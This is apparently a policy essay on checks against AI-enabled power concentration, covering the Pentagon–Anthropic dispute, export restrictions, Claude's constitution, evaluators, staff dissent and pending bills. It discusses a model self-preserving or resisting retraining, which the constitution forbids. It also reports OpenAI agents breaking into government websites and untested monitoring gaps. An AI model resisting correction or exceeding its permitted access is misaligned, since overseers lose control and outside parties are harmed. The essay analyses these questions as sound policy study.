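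The department argues that it, not a supplier, should decide which lawful operations the armed forces carry out. It also feared that Anthropic could interfere with those operations. A federal appeals court in Washington accepted this by two votes to one on 25 September. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude’s design" to stop it from doing work the department considered authorized (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

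Anthropic says that it was protecting two limits and that the government punished it for doing so. *Anthropic – Pentagon emails reveal the real fight* (Constantin, 2026) reports that emails between Amodei and a senior Pentagon official support the first claim, because the two sides were arguing about safeguards, not about whether the department could have Claude at all. The second claim has some support in court. The department used two separate legal powers against the company, and in August a federal judge in California found its use of one of them illegal. Open Magazine's *The Claude War* describes that ruling as a finding of retaliation for protected speech.

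On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argues that the September ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence that they are hostile, and that he skipped the notice and chance to reply that Congress requires (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not answered by 20 November, when Morse wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that he expected it to agree, because it has overturned rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

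The department has been replacing Claude. Vincent (2026) reports in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that, in September, officials planned to move all classified AI work to other systems by October and were already introducing leading models adapted for military use. One supplier's refusal therefore delayed and inconvenienced the department but didn't stop it from getting capable AI.

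Hegseth would have been using ordinary, legitimate authority if he had just bought from another supplier. The label is disputed because it also put pressure on other firms, and because one court has upheld it while another has found a parallel measure unlawful. The case is evidence that a government will use strong legal powers against a company that withholds permission. It isn't evidence that the department was spying on Americans with Claude, because the argument was about permission for future uses.

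"Any lawful use" also relies heavily on the law to prevent abuse. As with Davidson's robot soldiers, existing statutes might allow things their drafters never considered, such as surveillance that was impractical until AI could read what was collected. Anthropic's contract filled such gaps with the judgement of an unelected private company. Congress could fill them with legislation, so that less would depend on the goodwill of the company or the department.

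### The directive of 12 June

Three months after the label, another department, Commerce, acted against Anthropic. On Friday 12 June, three days after the company released Mythos 5 and Fable 5, the department barred foreign nationals from both models. The order covered foreigners living in the United States as well as those abroad, which probably helps to explain why Anthropic switched the models off for everyone instead of checking each user's nationality.

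Accounts differ on why the US restricted access to the models. *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks* (Chow, 2026) says officials had reportedly found ways around the models' safeguards. *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026) says the department lifted the order on 30 June after a review of national security concerns. But according to *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (Zafar, 2026), the government never explained the restrictions, even to Anthropic after lifting them.

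If a model could help foreign attackers break into computers, suspending access while officials investigated would be a legitimate use of export law. The order also did not last long. But an unexplained order is hard to challenge, and the government was already fighting the company in court. No public evidence shows whether the two disputes were connected, which is a good reason to require officials to publish their grounds, or at least show them to a judge.

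Customers had no say. A hospital or newspaper that had started to rely on Fable 5 lost it for 18 days because of a decision it could neither see nor appeal. This may be the most important feature of the case for the theory of AI-enabled power, because once people depend on AI for their work, whoever can switch it off has power over them, even without ordering it to do anything harmful.

### Which checks bind whom

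The company heads and officials in these cases faced very different restraints, and most of the restraints now under discussion would bind only one of the two groups:

| Check | Does it bind a company head? | Does it bind a government? | Who could remove it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals trained into a model | Only until somebody retrains the model | Only while it needs that company's model | The company, or a government that changes supplier |
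| Evaluators inside companies | Weakly, through exposure | No | The company, unless a law requires them |
| Staff dissent | Yes, while the company needs its staff | Indirectly, if a supplier's staff refuse | An employer who dismisses staff or replaces them with AI |
| White House pledge | Hardly at all | No | Any of the signatories |
| Courts | Yes | Yes, but slowly | Neither alone, unless a government ignores rulings |
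| Bills before Congress | Yes, if they pass | No, and they would add to its powers | Congress, or officials who don't enforce them |

Of these, only courts have already forced both sides to defend themselves in public, but they are slow compared with AI progress. The appeals court ruled almost seven months after Hegseth's determination. At the latest growth rate METR reported, AI time horizons would more than triple in that time.

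### Rules that tell a model to refuse its maker

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026 and used in training, directs the model to refuse to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. Anthropic wants Claude's refusal to restrain power grabs, as the reluctance of soldiers and officials once did. Claude is supposed to judge whether a use of power is legitimate by considering whether the process is fair, whether courts, elections or a free press can hold the person to account, and whether the person is acting openly.

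OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, is less specific about coups. It commits the company not to let people use its models for persecution, for mass surveillance, or to erode participation in civic life.

Such rules could stop an executive who types an improper request, but they are much weaker against one who controls training. The constitution also tells Claude not to resist when Anthropic legitimately decides to correct, retrain or shut it down. Claude may refuse to take part in something, but it shouldn't sabotage the company's work or try to preserve itself. This makes sense because training could give a model bad values without anybody noticing, and people would then need to be able to fix it. A model that resisted a corrupt chief executive might also resist engineers trying to repair it.

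The constitution is meant to deal with this by distinguishing Anthropic's official decisions from those of an employee who bypasses its official processes. That protects against a rogue engineer, but if the founders and directors were the plotters, they could put the decision to retrain Claude through the proper channels. The constitution also covers only Anthropic's general-release models, and the company trains some specialised models that don't fully follow it.

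Such a rule creates a different problem for governments, because Claude would have to refuse some orders from the state to stop a president from using it to break the law. The Defense Department told the court it feared something close to this. A ministry that wants obedient AI can buy from another supplier, so refusals would constrain governments more if every company trained its AI to refuse by the same legal standard.

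### Outsiders and staff inside the companies

No one can object to a change in training unless someone can see it. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six people from METR access much like that of its own employees. It compared them to the examiners that American regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Other outside evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish.

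OpenAI followed a month later with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The company has agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each covering a defined area of work. The four groups publish independently, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Outsiders do find things that a company has missed. *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) reports that researchers at Transluce found OpenAI's agents had got into websites of two US government bodies, which OpenAI hadn't noticed. But that was an accident, and nobody at OpenAI had tried to hide it. A chief executive who planned to give an AI a secret loyalty would try to hide it from evaluators, and an agreed scope for the evaluators' work might make that easier.

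The comparison with bank examiners also makes the arrangement look stronger than it is. A bank can't send its examiners home because a regulator with legal powers sent them, whereas the AI companies invited their evaluators. Anthropic also had METR leave evidence out of its October report. These evaluators make it harder for a company head to keep a secret, which is useful, but they can't order the company to do anything.

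Employees see more of what a company does than any visitor. *Pacing the Frontier*, which employees signed in July, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately slowing automated AI development. Signing took little courage, because Amodei and other senior figures at several companies signed too. A better test of staff dissent is what happens to employees whose managers disagree with them.

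Months before the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI staff told management that nobody was adequately monitoring new models during tests. They were free to speak, but it made no difference. Görgen, who cites the New York Times, writes that managers answered that testing had to move quickly to meet the release schedule.

On 9 October, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. OpenAI said that an investigation had found a "breach of trust" because the three had broken its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

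The three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three wrote that they feared OpenAI's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. A company needs to protect secrets, since a leaked model or training method could help criminals and competitors, and somebody can raise a valid concern and still break a reasonable rule. Whichever account is true, a colleague who notices something odd in a training run and isn't sure whether she may mention it to METR will now give more weight to the risk of losing her job. OpenAI's agreement with METR the following month might help if it makes clear what employees may tell the evaluators.

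Staff dissent is still one of the stronger checks on a company head, though it will weaken as AI takes over more of the research. Bengio's call for safety-minded staff to leave the leading companies could weaken it sooner, because the people most likely to object would no longer see what was happening inside.

### The White House pledge

On 29 September, about 20 technology executives and investors attended a lunch at the White House, where President Trump and the heads of the largest companies signed a "morally binding" commitment. According to Görgen, a critic of the agreement, the terms the White House released encourage companies to adopt internal controls during training, appoint a team to prevent unintended intrusions, and hire an outside auditor who reports to an independent committee.

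Mark Zuckerberg of Meta explained that the committee receiving auditors' reports is each company's own board. He chairs Meta's board and controls most of the shareholder votes, so an auditor who suspected him of wrongdoing would have to report it to a board he dominates. No public authority receives the reports. The Speaker of the House of Representatives mentioned "consequences" for companies that break the agreement but didn't say what they would be.

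The pledge is mainly a response to AI agents breaking into other people's computers. Even if every company kept it, it would do little to stop a chief executive or a president who gave a harmful order on purpose.

Competition also puts pressure on voluntary promises. In *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Martin compares the companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each would accept limits if the others did but none wants to accept them alone. He was writing about slowing development, shortly after the heads of the leading companies had all called for it. Shares in AI companies fell that week, a sign that investors disliked the idea. The same pressure would apply to any safeguard that caused one company, but not its rivals, to lose customers. A law that bound all the companies could remove this problem.

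### The bills in Congress

By 4 December, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals to regulate the most advanced AI, and none had become law. *The strongest AI bills yet*, in Transformer, compares them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. All three would leave stronger state laws in place.

| Proposal | Sponsor | What sets it apart |
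|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Representative Lori Trahan | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff | Requires approval before a company releases an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act | A discussion draft with one Republican backer | Puts government evaluators inside companies, makes developers liable for unintended harm to others, and allows limits on how fast capabilities grow |

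The SAFE AI Act would do the most to restrain a company head, because a company couldn't turn away government evaluators. A requirement for approval before release would do less, because it wouldn't cover a system kept in the laboratory. Liability for *unintended* actions wouldn't apply if an AI did exactly what its owner told it to do.

Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect 18 months after it passed. If Congress passed it on 1 January 2027, they would take effect in the middle of 2028. The AI Futures Project now expects AI that can replace a company's human researchers to arrive before then.

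None of the three would do much to restrain a president. They would give new powers to the Commerce Department, which answers to the president and issued the June directive without a public explanation. With the power to block dangerous models, a regulator could stop a reckless company, but a dishonest regulator could also threaten to block the products of any company that refused to help with surveillance.

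A competing draft bill would put tighter limits on the government. On 16 October, Politico published the confidential draft, which Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Evaluators would not need a licence, and the bill would override some state laws, though Anthropic said it would rewrite that part. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress, and it would restrain Anthropic less.

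The requirement to go to court would still have changed what happened in June, when officials took two models away from every customer without giving Anthropic a reason. Congress could keep that requirement but lower the threshold, so that a regulator could act quickly on a serious risk and would have to justify its action to a judge within days.
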